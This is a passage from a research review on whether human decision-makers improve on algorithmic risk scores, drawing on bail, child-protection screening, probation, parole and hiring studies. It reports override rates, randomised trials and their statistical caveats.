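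Angelova and colleagues also point out that the judges could have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. But because 6,500 more people would have been free, the number of people who missed court or had a new arrest would have risen from about 5,000 to about 5,600 over the period. Whether releasing everyone would have been better depends on how a court weighs jail against misconduct.

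The comparison with the algorithm depends less on the extrapolation. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each risk cut-off, then assumed the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the comparison between judges, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that every jailed defendant would have misbehaved or that none would.

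This method requires both near-random assignment and a single legal goal, and many courts don't have a single goal. A judge passing sentence may properly consider deterrence or punishment as well as the risk of a new crime, so a higher reoffending rate would not show that she had chosen badly. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, but both figures come from one city and one algorithm.

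### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. As McKay notes, only lenient decisions can produce a visible mistake, and a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for that mistake.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea with a change in Kentucky law. Judges there already saw an algorithm's rating of each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended against money bail for defendants rated low or moderate, but the algorithm's calculation stayed the same. If a recommendation affects judges only by telling them about risk, this one should not have changed their decisions, because they could already see the rating.

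According to McKay, judges set no money bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases in the months before the law. Albright compared the change in those cases with the change in high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation, and found that the law raised the share released without money bail by about half. She found an increase of about 40% when she looked only at defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk, where a score of 13 points led to a recommendation of leniency and 14 did not.

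This could be partly because the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases, based on how their decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she attributed a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions near the upper boundary to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without an algorithm.

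The pattern fits the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which a mistake is worse for a judge if she made it against advice. It does not prove that judges were thinking about blame, because respect for the law could produce the same increase. Some judges may have taken the recommendation as the legislature's view of how to weigh needless detention against misconduct, and deferred to it for that reason. Many judges also resisted the recommendation. If the share released without money bail rose by half from 32%, judges still demanded money in about half the cases where the law recommended against it.

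This kind of cover could make any recommendation harder to reject, good or bad. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of sentencing guidelines, in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges' sentences moved with the miscalculated recommendations. She also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall.

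### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Both the city and Kentucky lack a randomly chosen group of cases in which the judge had no algorithm. Imai, Jiang and colleagues created such a group in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, using age and eight or so facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turned the score into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the score and the recommendation only if the case number was even.

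Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Staff had calculated a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could count how often the judge's decision differed from a recommendation the judge had not seen. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
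|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Demanded cash when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Gave a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Demanded cash, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The override rates in the right-hand column are close to the 12% and 54% in the mid-Atlantic city. The left-hand column shows that the judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by fewer than six percentage points, to 75.5%. An agency that recorded only the 75.5% might conclude that the algorithm was guiding three decisions in four. Seeing the recommendation also had almost no effect on how many people faced cash bail, though it did affect which people did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at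 most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The larger effect in Kentucky came from a recommendation that a legislature had endorsed.

Selective labels could have prevented the researchers from measuring whether the small change made decisions better. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records reveal only the first. But the second equals the share of people given cash bail minus those among them who would have misbehaved, and that last group is everyone who would misbehave on a signature bond minus those who actually did. Adding the two kinds of error gives

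error rate = 2 × (share of all cases in which a person on a signature bond misbehaves) + (share given cash bail) − (share who would misbehave if everyone had a signature bond).

Nobody knows the last term, but randomisation makes it the same, on average, for cases with and without the score, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. In the counts from the paper by Imai and colleagues, people on signature bonds who missed court made up 23.1% of all cases without the score and 23.3% with it. Doubling that difference and adding the 0.4-point difference in cash bail gives an error rate about 0.8 percentage points higher when the judge saw the score. For new crimes, the same calculation gives an error rate about 1.7 points lower. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

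They also estimated that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judge saw the score. A large language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than their algorithm. The Wisconsin recommendations were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge demanded it in about 25%. Most defendants do not misbehave, so a rule that demands cash from more of them will usually make more errors if both kinds of error count equally, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. The comparison in the mid-Atlantic city removes this difference by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin judge may therefore have been right to override a cut-off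 that was too strict, without being any better than the algorithm at telling which defendants were dangerous.

The Wisconsin judge may also have been better informed than the city's judges. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family, while the city's judges mostly decided from a short report before the hearing. Or the Wisconsin judge may have resembled the best 10% of the city's judges. Whether the cut-off is right also depends on values. Imai and colleagues consider the recommendations too severe unless a court thinks a new crime is much worse than a decision that may jail someone needlessly.

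## Field trials and a software fault in child protection

Bail researchers have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Child-protection researchers can use hospital records, which provide an outcome for every case because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their families. However, the records cannot show what would have happened if staff had decided differently.

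### A score that leaves out the allegation

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a US child-protection agency, staff must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. Each year, agencies receive about four million of these reports, called referrals, and investigate roughly half. An unnecessary investigation can distress and stigmatise a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

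Some agencies now give staff a score from 1 to 20 for each child. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a large Colorado county where the score predicts the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, so a difference of a few points reflects a much larger difference in risk at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

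The score depends mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection. It does not reflect the current allegation, because the text of a new referral never reaches the servers that calculate the score. Staff therefore always have information that the score omits, and it can be decisive. State law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. Staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, however long the child's history or high the score.

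Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it depends partly on officials' decisions. The developers chose it as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool in 2016 that at first also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Later versions dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

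The Colorado tool had no cut-off and did not recommend decisions, so an override there can only mean departing from the ranking the scores imply. Allegheny's tool made a recommendation in the most serious cases. If any child in a referral had a removal score of 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

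Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five staff discussed each referral and had to agree on a decision. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the team could see, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Staff did not have to look at the scores, but their notes recorded the scores in at least 73% of the decisions where they were available.

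Children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose scores were not (about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17). The share of families investigated stayed at about 30%, so more investigations do not explain the difference. Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29% reduction. With the February 2026 figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so the injury result narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

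A broader measure meets that standard. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). By comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who went into foster care during the trial than among the others. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. All six fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results, though the weakest had a p-value of 0.10.

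For 11% of the children assigned to have their scores available, staff tried to view the score but the system was down. These children did about as well as the comparison group, which is what we would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, but their trial belongs to a research programme led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, and Vaithianathan and her colleagues built it. The data on the main outcomes came from hospitals, which had no part in the screening decisions.

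### Better choices without following the ranking

With or without the tool, the teams investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, so they did not improve outcomes by investigating the highest-scoring children. If their choices had been completely unrelated to the scores, they would have disagreed with a rule that investigated the top-scoring 30% in about 42% of cases. In 21% of cases they would have investigated a child the rule passed over, and in another 21% they would have passed over a child the rule selected.

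The teams with scores nevertheless seem to have chosen better. The harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower among children they decided not to investigate than among children turned away by teams without scores, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Since neither group was investigated, it suggests that the teams with scores were better at recognising children who could safely go without an investigation. The evidence from investigated children is firmer. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children referred by teams with scores, compared with 6% for teams without. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder in one group.

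Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history. Staff could already look up nearly everything the algorithm used, but doing so took effort, and the score may have left them more time to consider whether the new allegation changed the picture. The staff's notes offer some support for this. When scores were available, staff were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use timing words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the reduction in harm was in the more complex cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes.

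These word counts are indirect evidence of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded staff to consider the family's history. If it did, the teams benefited from having the tool but needed little of the information in the score.

Staff may also have had a good reason not to investigate every child with a high score. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores within the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. A child whose family had only recently begun to struggle could have a lower score but benefit more from an investigation.

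### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial is good evidence that staff did better with the tool than without it. Complementarity also requires them to do better than the algorithm alone, but the trial had no group of children whose cases the algorithm decided. The law prevented this by requiring an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore tried to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, in two ways.

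The researchers first imagined an algorithm that selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They applied this rule to the comparison group, where teams had decided without scores, and sorted the children into four categories.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
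| **Team did not investigate** | Use the actual outcome, minus an assumed benefit from investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

Only the two categories where the team and the algorithm disagree require assumptions. The assumption in the top right is generous to the algorithm, because some children whom the team investigated were probably safer as a result. In the bottom left, the researchers tried many different values for the benefit of an investigation, but did not let a child's harm fall below the level for someone with no relevant hospital visits. This limit matters because 57% of the children in the trial had no hospital visit of any kind after their referral, and an investigation could not improve that record.

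Even with these assumptions, the algorithm alone was estimated to do slightly worse than teams with the tool actually did, as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. If investigations reduced harm by more than that, the two did about equally well. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Grimon and Mills call this a best case for the algorithm, which would make a tie impressive for the human teams. But it may not be the best possible case, because they assumed that an investigation would reduce every child's harm by the same amount, down to the limit. The most badly harmed 1% of children scored 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average on the index. If the algorithm would have picked out a few of these children, and an early investigation would have prevented most of the harm to them, the calculation understates what the algorithm could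 have done.

In the second exercise, Grimon and Mills examined whether the agency should have forced teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had declined to investigate. In the comparison group, where teams had not seen the scores, these children's harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring an investigation could have reached some children in serious danger. Where teams had seen the scores, the harm index of the children they did not investigate was only about 0.1 standard deviations above the same average.

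This suggests that most of the teams' decisions to pass over a top-scoring child were reasonable, and that a mandatory rule would have added many investigations for little benefit. However, the estimated reduction in harm is imprecise (p = 0.070), and the children's level of harm does not show how much harm an investigation would have prevented. Some children with average outcomes might still have benefited from one.

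The trial provides randomised evidence for half of the claim that people and an algorithm can do better together than either alone, and plausible but assumption-dependent evidence for the other half. It is still the strongest field evidence for that claim. The bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked, yet 90% of them did worse than it did. Unlike the judges, the child-protection teams knew exactly what their algorithm left out, and their members could correct one another. In their review of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains from combining people and AI where people were better at the task than the AI.

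### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test whether staff would reject wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that after the county's tool went into use in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros. A family with a long record could therefore be scored as though it had little or none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

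The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data. For each of 11,802 referrals up to December 2017, they could compare the score staff had seen with the correct one. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated all cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was right.

Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were also about equally likely to investigate a family that should have had a "mandatory" flag whether its displayed score was high or low. This held even when the displayed removal score was more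 than 12 points too low.

Most of these overrides were corrective, at least judging by the recalculated score and the investigators' later decisions. They prevented omission errors when a low score gave no warning. But the investigators worked for the same agency and could see the same family histories, so their decision to open a case is weaker confirmation than a hospital record.

Staff were less successful at rejecting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate about 43% of the cases where a mandatory flag was wrong, only about 1.3 times the rate of 34% for all cases with a mandatory flag. A more detailed analysis in a later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, included only 41 cases with a wrong flag, too few for a firm conclusion. It did find some sign of commission errors, since staff appeared more likely to investigate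 these families than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged staff from rejecting wrong flags.

The fault did not affect families at random, so it was not a proper experiment. The researchers could partly predict from a family's other data whether its score would be wrong. Families with underestimated scores also seem to have been at greater risk than families with the same correct score and no error. Staff may have investigated them more often because of alarming facts in the call or the record, without noticing anything odd about the score. This makes no difference to the child's safety, but it means the study does not show that staff could recognise a faulty score.

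Alternatively, staff may have avoided being misled mainly by paying little attention to the scores. They did not ignore the tool altogether. After it arrived, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose true score was high enough for a flag, and fell among cases with low and moderate scores. But once Fogliato and colleagues allowed for the flagged cases and for differences in allegations and staff, they found no clear overall change in how closely decisions followed the score.

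De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could correct the errors. Staff still had access to the full records, so they could see the right information even when the algorithm had read it as zero. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that may disappear as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the decisions of less experienced Allegheny staff matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Newer staff might therefore have been more vulnerable to a fault like the one in 2016, though they need not be worse at the job when the scores are right.

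### Which scores staff ignored

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what workers said about scores before deciding, which records of decisions do not show. It uses verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 referrals. The county had randomly selected some of the teams to see scores. None of the researchers had helped to develop the scoring tool.

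The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. This was fairly sensible, because a middling score would seldom give a team much reason to change its mind. In Douglas County, every score below 9 represented less than a 5% chance of removal, while a score of 20 represented a 35% chance.

The teams also tended to discount scores that conflicted with their own assessment. They said the algorithm gave too much weight to old history or particular risk factors and did not account for the context. These criticisms were partly correct, since the tool worked from past records. But a team can make the same criticisms of any unwelcome score, including one that should have changed its decision. The researchers found no principled opposition to the tool, and only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score.

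Two changes seem few compared with the improvement in the Colorado trial, but a transcript shows a change only if someone expresses one view, sees the score and then adopts another. If the score leads a team to ask a better question about the child's father, the transcript will not show what the team would have decided without it. Grimon and Mills could detect such influence because they had a comparison group, but they studied a different county, where staff may have used the tool better. The Douglas County transcripts came from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. They could not detect effects on children's later outcomes because of disruption from Covid-19 and the trial's design.

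### Scores shown only in the morning

Another large county in the western United States introduced its tool in December 2021. Teams met in the morning and the afternoon, but because of a technical limitation, only the morning teams could see the scores. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to study the tool's effects. Vaithianathan helped develop this family of tools. The data contained about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child in one referral, but the main regressions used only 6,845.

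Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the scores made teams less likely to investigate low-risk children. When teams did act on a low-risk referral, they were more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment over a formal investigation. The scores made no clear difference for high-risk children. The average effect on investigations across all children was small, and in most versions of the analysis it could have been due to chance.

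The effects also faded over time, even though staff consulted the tool more often. Staff may have learned from it and no longer needed to see the score, or they may have opened it out of routine and disregarded it. Haim and Vaithianathan cannot tell which. They also suggest that the algorithm may have become less accurate.

The study's design makes even the small effects uncertain. The researchers describe it as a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but they acknowledge among the study's limitations that this comparison was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating the two kinds of session throughout the period. The study therefore mainly compares morning and afternoon teams after the tool arrived, and those teams differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. Something other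 than the tool must have caused that gap, since the researchers estimate that the tool slightly reduced investigations.

Haim and Vaithianathan also conclude that a policy based on the scores would have performed better than staff. They judged both by how well each predicted removal from home, the same outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. Staff had to apply a legal test to the current allegation, so they could be right to turn away a child with a high risk of removal. A fairer comparison would use an outcome outside the agency's control, such as one drawn from hospital records, as in the Colorado trial.

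One result fits the Douglas County transcripts. The county's screen used colours to mark risk categories, and teams investigated more often when a child's risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red. Most other colour changes had no clear effect. The county had attached no recommendation to any colour, but staff may have read red as a recommendation to investigate.

### Race and the choice of comparison

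Whether the human decisions reduced racial disparities depends on the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues calculated investigation rates in Allegheny County before and after the county adopted the tool, and under a hypothetical rule in which the algorithm alone chose the same number of cases.

| | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
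| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Algorithm alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By this count, the tool did not change the gap between groups, but staff kept it smaller than it would have been had the algorithm decided alone. Staff did not appear to follow the scores more readily for one race than for another. Their decisions differed from the algorithm's because they considered other facts.

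Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They analysed four years of Allegheny decisions, interviewed staff, and compared staff using the tool with the algorithm alone. Haim and Vaithianathan cite the paper as evidence that staff may deliberately moderate the algorithm's recommendations.

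Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan instead asked whether disparities changed when the county introduced the tool. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, gaps between Black and white children narrowed in investigations, case openings and removals from home. On this account the tool reduced disparities, while Cheng's group credits the staff who departed from it. Both can be right, because a tool can lead staff to treat families more equally than before even if its own ranking would treat them less equally. But the narrowing conflicts with Fogliato and colleagues' finding that the gap did not change. The studies used different methods, and Rittenhouse's group includes a developer of the tool, so an independent analysis of the same records would be useful.

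Results from one county may not apply to others. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After agencies adopted predictive tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children. Many of these agencies used the tools at a later stage than Allegheny or Colorado did, after an investigation had begun.

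In the Colorado trial, the tool appeared to reduce a large racial disparity in investigations. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the exact size of the change is unreliable. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams made on their own.

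More equal investigation rates could still be harmful if the agency stopped protecting children who needed help. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among low-scoring Black children, but the group was too small to rule one out. They also estimated that the tool roughly halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. An earlier version of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for these reductions, but that evidence came from an error in how the researchers' software handled the test. In the corrected analysis, the reductions could be due to chance.

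## Follow-up of overridden cases: probation risk levels and hospital drug alerts

Many agencies and hospitals record each override and what happened afterwards. Researchers usually use these records to check either whether the operator predicted later events more accurately than the algorithm did, or whether the outcome was better than it would have been without the override. In probation, these two checks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision.

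### Raised risk levels in US federal probation

Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who are on probation or have recently left prison. Officers score each person on the 15 items of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which covers criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. People at higher levels get closer supervision. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can choose another one if a supervisor approves.

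Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017 and checked whether each was rearrested within two years. Officers had overridden the risk level for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. Slightly more than half were policy overrides, and the rest were discretionary. The policies covered people convicted of sex offences, people with persistent violence or severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records.

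The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), as in the chest X-ray experiment. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC of original levels | AUC after the override |
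|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Every kind of override made the levels less accurate, but most of the overall fall came from one policy, under which officers moved 93% of the people in the sex-offence group to the high level. When nearly everyone has the same level, nearly every comparison between people is a tie, so the AUC is close to 0.5 no matter how much the officers know. The drop to 0.51 is evidence against the policy but little evidence about the officers' judgement. When officers used their own judgement, the AUC fell by much less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

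AUC counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for rape, so supporters of the sex-offence policy could argue that it is the wrong measure for a policy meant to "err on the side of caution" about the gravest crimes. But other federal research found that the PCRA predicts violent reoffending by people convicted of sex offences, and that many of them have fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. The federal system has since changed its policy and now requires officers to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level.

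The AUC figures also cover only the overridden cases. Nine in ten people kept their original risk level, so the loss of accuracy across the whole federal caseload was probably much smaller.

### What the officers knew

Officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing. They most often cited drug or alcohol problems (25% of these overrides), followed by mental health (14%), failure to comply with conditions (12%) and violence (12%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, so an officer who raises a man's level because of his drug use may be counting it twice. Cohen and colleagues call this double counting. The radiologists reading chest X-rays seem to have made the same mistake.

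Other reasons had little to do with risk. In about 9% of discretionary overrides, officers mentioned that the person had a location-monitoring condition, which adds to the officer's workload. An officer who raises a level to reflect workload is not making a prediction, so judging that override by its accuracy is unfair.

The researchers also matched overridden people with others who had similar PCRA scores, age, sex and race, lived in the same judicial district, and had kept their original risk level. The table compares the two groups for discretionary overrides. The matched group's figures are approximate because they come from rounded regression results.

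| Risk level | New arrests among matched people who kept this level | New arrests among people whom officers moved out of this level | New arrests among people whom officers moved into this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 7% | 7.4% | few cases |
| Low/moderate | about 17% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | about 27% | 29.3% | 18.1% |

People whom officers moved out of a risk level had slightly more new arrests than similar people who stayed there, so the officers may have known something useful. But the officers corrected far too much, since the people they moved into the low/moderate level had less than half as many arrests as those whose scores had put them there.

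Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research, much of it Canadian. In one study of 26,150 adults, officers changed the risk level for 35% of those convicted of sex crimes and 15% of the others. Overall, they raised the level for 14.9% and lowered it for 1.6%. In a study of 388 young offenders, officers raised the level for 74% of those with sexual offences and 42% of the rest, and never lowered it. In both studies, the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

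In a third Canadian study, by Guay and Parent, most overrides lowered the risk level instead of raising it. Officers changed the level of 6.5% of 3,646 adults, lowering 144 levels and raising 93. The AUC for these people still fell, so too much caution cannot be the only reason that overrides reduce accuracy. Accuracy also fell in a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, but by little enough that the drop could be due to chance.

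### When supervision prevents the predicted crime

The main objection to these accuracy studies is that a risk level changes how officers treat a person. If an override leads to closer supervision and that supervision prevents crime, the override will look like a wrong prediction.

Suppose 100 people on probation have a low risk score. An officer correctly suspects that the score is missing something and that 30 of them would otherwise be arrested again, so she moves all 100 to the high level. The frequent visits and drug treatment that come with that level prevent 20 of the 30 arrests. The records then show only ten arrests among 100 people labelled "high", so the original score seems to have been right and the officer seems to have exaggerated the risk.

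Cohen and colleagues respond that 15.0% of the overridden people had a new arrest whether one sorts them by their original or their changed levels, and conclude that the overrides merely reshuffled the same people. But the two percentages would match however well the supervision worked. In the example, the total is ten arrests under either set of labels, because all ten happened after the officer increased supervision. Those ten need to be compared with the 30 arrests that would have happened without her override, but the records don't include that number.

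The matched comparison partly addresses the objection. People whom officers moved into the low/moderate level should have had about the same supervision as people whose scores put them there, so supervision alone cannot easily explain why the moved group had less than half as many arrests. The moved group was probably much less risky to begin with. Its members could still have been riskier than people who stayed at the original level, and could also have benefited from the extra supervision.

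Closer supervision can also raise the number of arrests, because an officer who visits more often and orders more drug tests has more chances to discover a crime. An upward override would then help to confirm the prediction it was based on. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning similar people to closer or lighter supervision.

### Less reoffending after upward overrides in Georgia

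In the working paper *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) try to measure how overrides affect reoffending among parolees in the state of Georgia. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees. An algorithm there scores each parolee from 1 to 10. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the strictest level, for 9 and 10. The main analysis covers 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9).

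Officers overrode the algorithm upward, to stricter supervision, for 1,254 of these people and downward, to more lenient supervision, for 941. Within three years, 55% of those with an upward override were arrested again, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the recommendation and 63% of those with a downward override. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that upward overrides reduced the share arrested again by 5 to 8 percentage points. They found no significant change after downward overrides.

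These results favour the officers' decisions to override in both directions. Stricter supervision seems to have prevented crime, while more lenient supervision saved staff time with no clear increase in arrests. But this conclusion depends on whether the people in overridden cases were otherwise similar to the rest.

Assamidanov and Powell say they solved this problem through the random assignment of parole officers to parolees. They do not describe how the assignment worked, and their main calculation, which compares people with and without an override, does not use it. Even if officers were assigned randomly, their decisions to override would not be random, as Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge.

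Like the studies of bail judges, an analysis that used random assignment would compare everyone assigned to officers who often raise supervision levels with everyone assigned to officers who seldom do, including the many people whose level stayed the same. It would be less conclusive than the bail studies because the officer who sets the level also supervises the person afterwards, and officers who often override may differ in other ways, such as how much help they give.

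The cut-offs don't make the comparison fair either. Comparing people who score 5 with people who score 6 could show the effect of a "high" recommendation, because the two groups may be much alike. But Assamidanov and Powell compare people whom officers singled out with people whom they did not, and those groups can differ even when their scores are similar. The paper's own check found that officers were more likely to choose stricter supervision for men, for people with violent convictions and for people under electronic monitoring.

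The paper argues that this bias makes its result more convincing. If officers chose stricter supervision for people at higher risk, those people should have had more arrests, so the true benefit must be larger than the estimate. That would follow if the people they chose were more likely to be arrested again for any offense. However, those people had more past arrests for violence but fewer for drugs and property crime, and they were about a year older on average. An officer may reasonably worry most about a man with a violent past, even if he is less likely to be arrested again than someone with many thefts. If officers chose on that basis, the group would have had fewer arrests even without extra supervision.

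The estimated benefit fell from 7.4 points with no adjustments to 5.2 with all of them, so differences between the groups may explain part of it. But the last adjustment was for supervision activities, which can include drug tests and attendance at programmes. An upward override leads to more of these activities, so adjusting for them may remove part of the override's effect.

Accuracy and outcomes conflict most clearly among parolees for whom the algorithm recommended standard supervision. When officers followed the recommendation, 54.5% had a new arrest, compared with 51.8% when officers chose something stricter. These overrides were wrong if judged by accuracy, since the parolees given stricter supervision were slightly less likely to be arrested. But they may have been right if judged by outcomes, because the extra supervision may have reduced arrests. The difference is also small enough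 to be due to chance.

These studies provide good evidence that overrides make risk levels less accurate, but only weak evidence on whether overrides increase or reduce crime. Accuracy matters to an agency that uses risk levels to forecast its prison population, but one that uses them to decide whom to visit needs to know what the visits achieve.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In hiring, the objection about supervision matters much less, because choosing an applicant does little to change how suitable they are for the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant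 and left a higher-rated one unhired. Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after adjusting for the ratings of those who had applied. Turnover was costly for these firms, where the median worker stayed only 99 days. The study also found no sign that the exceptions produced faster workers, although it had output figures for only about a quarter of hires. Its main weakness is that it had no data on job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would show an exception although the manager had followed the test.

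### Doctors who departed from a guideline

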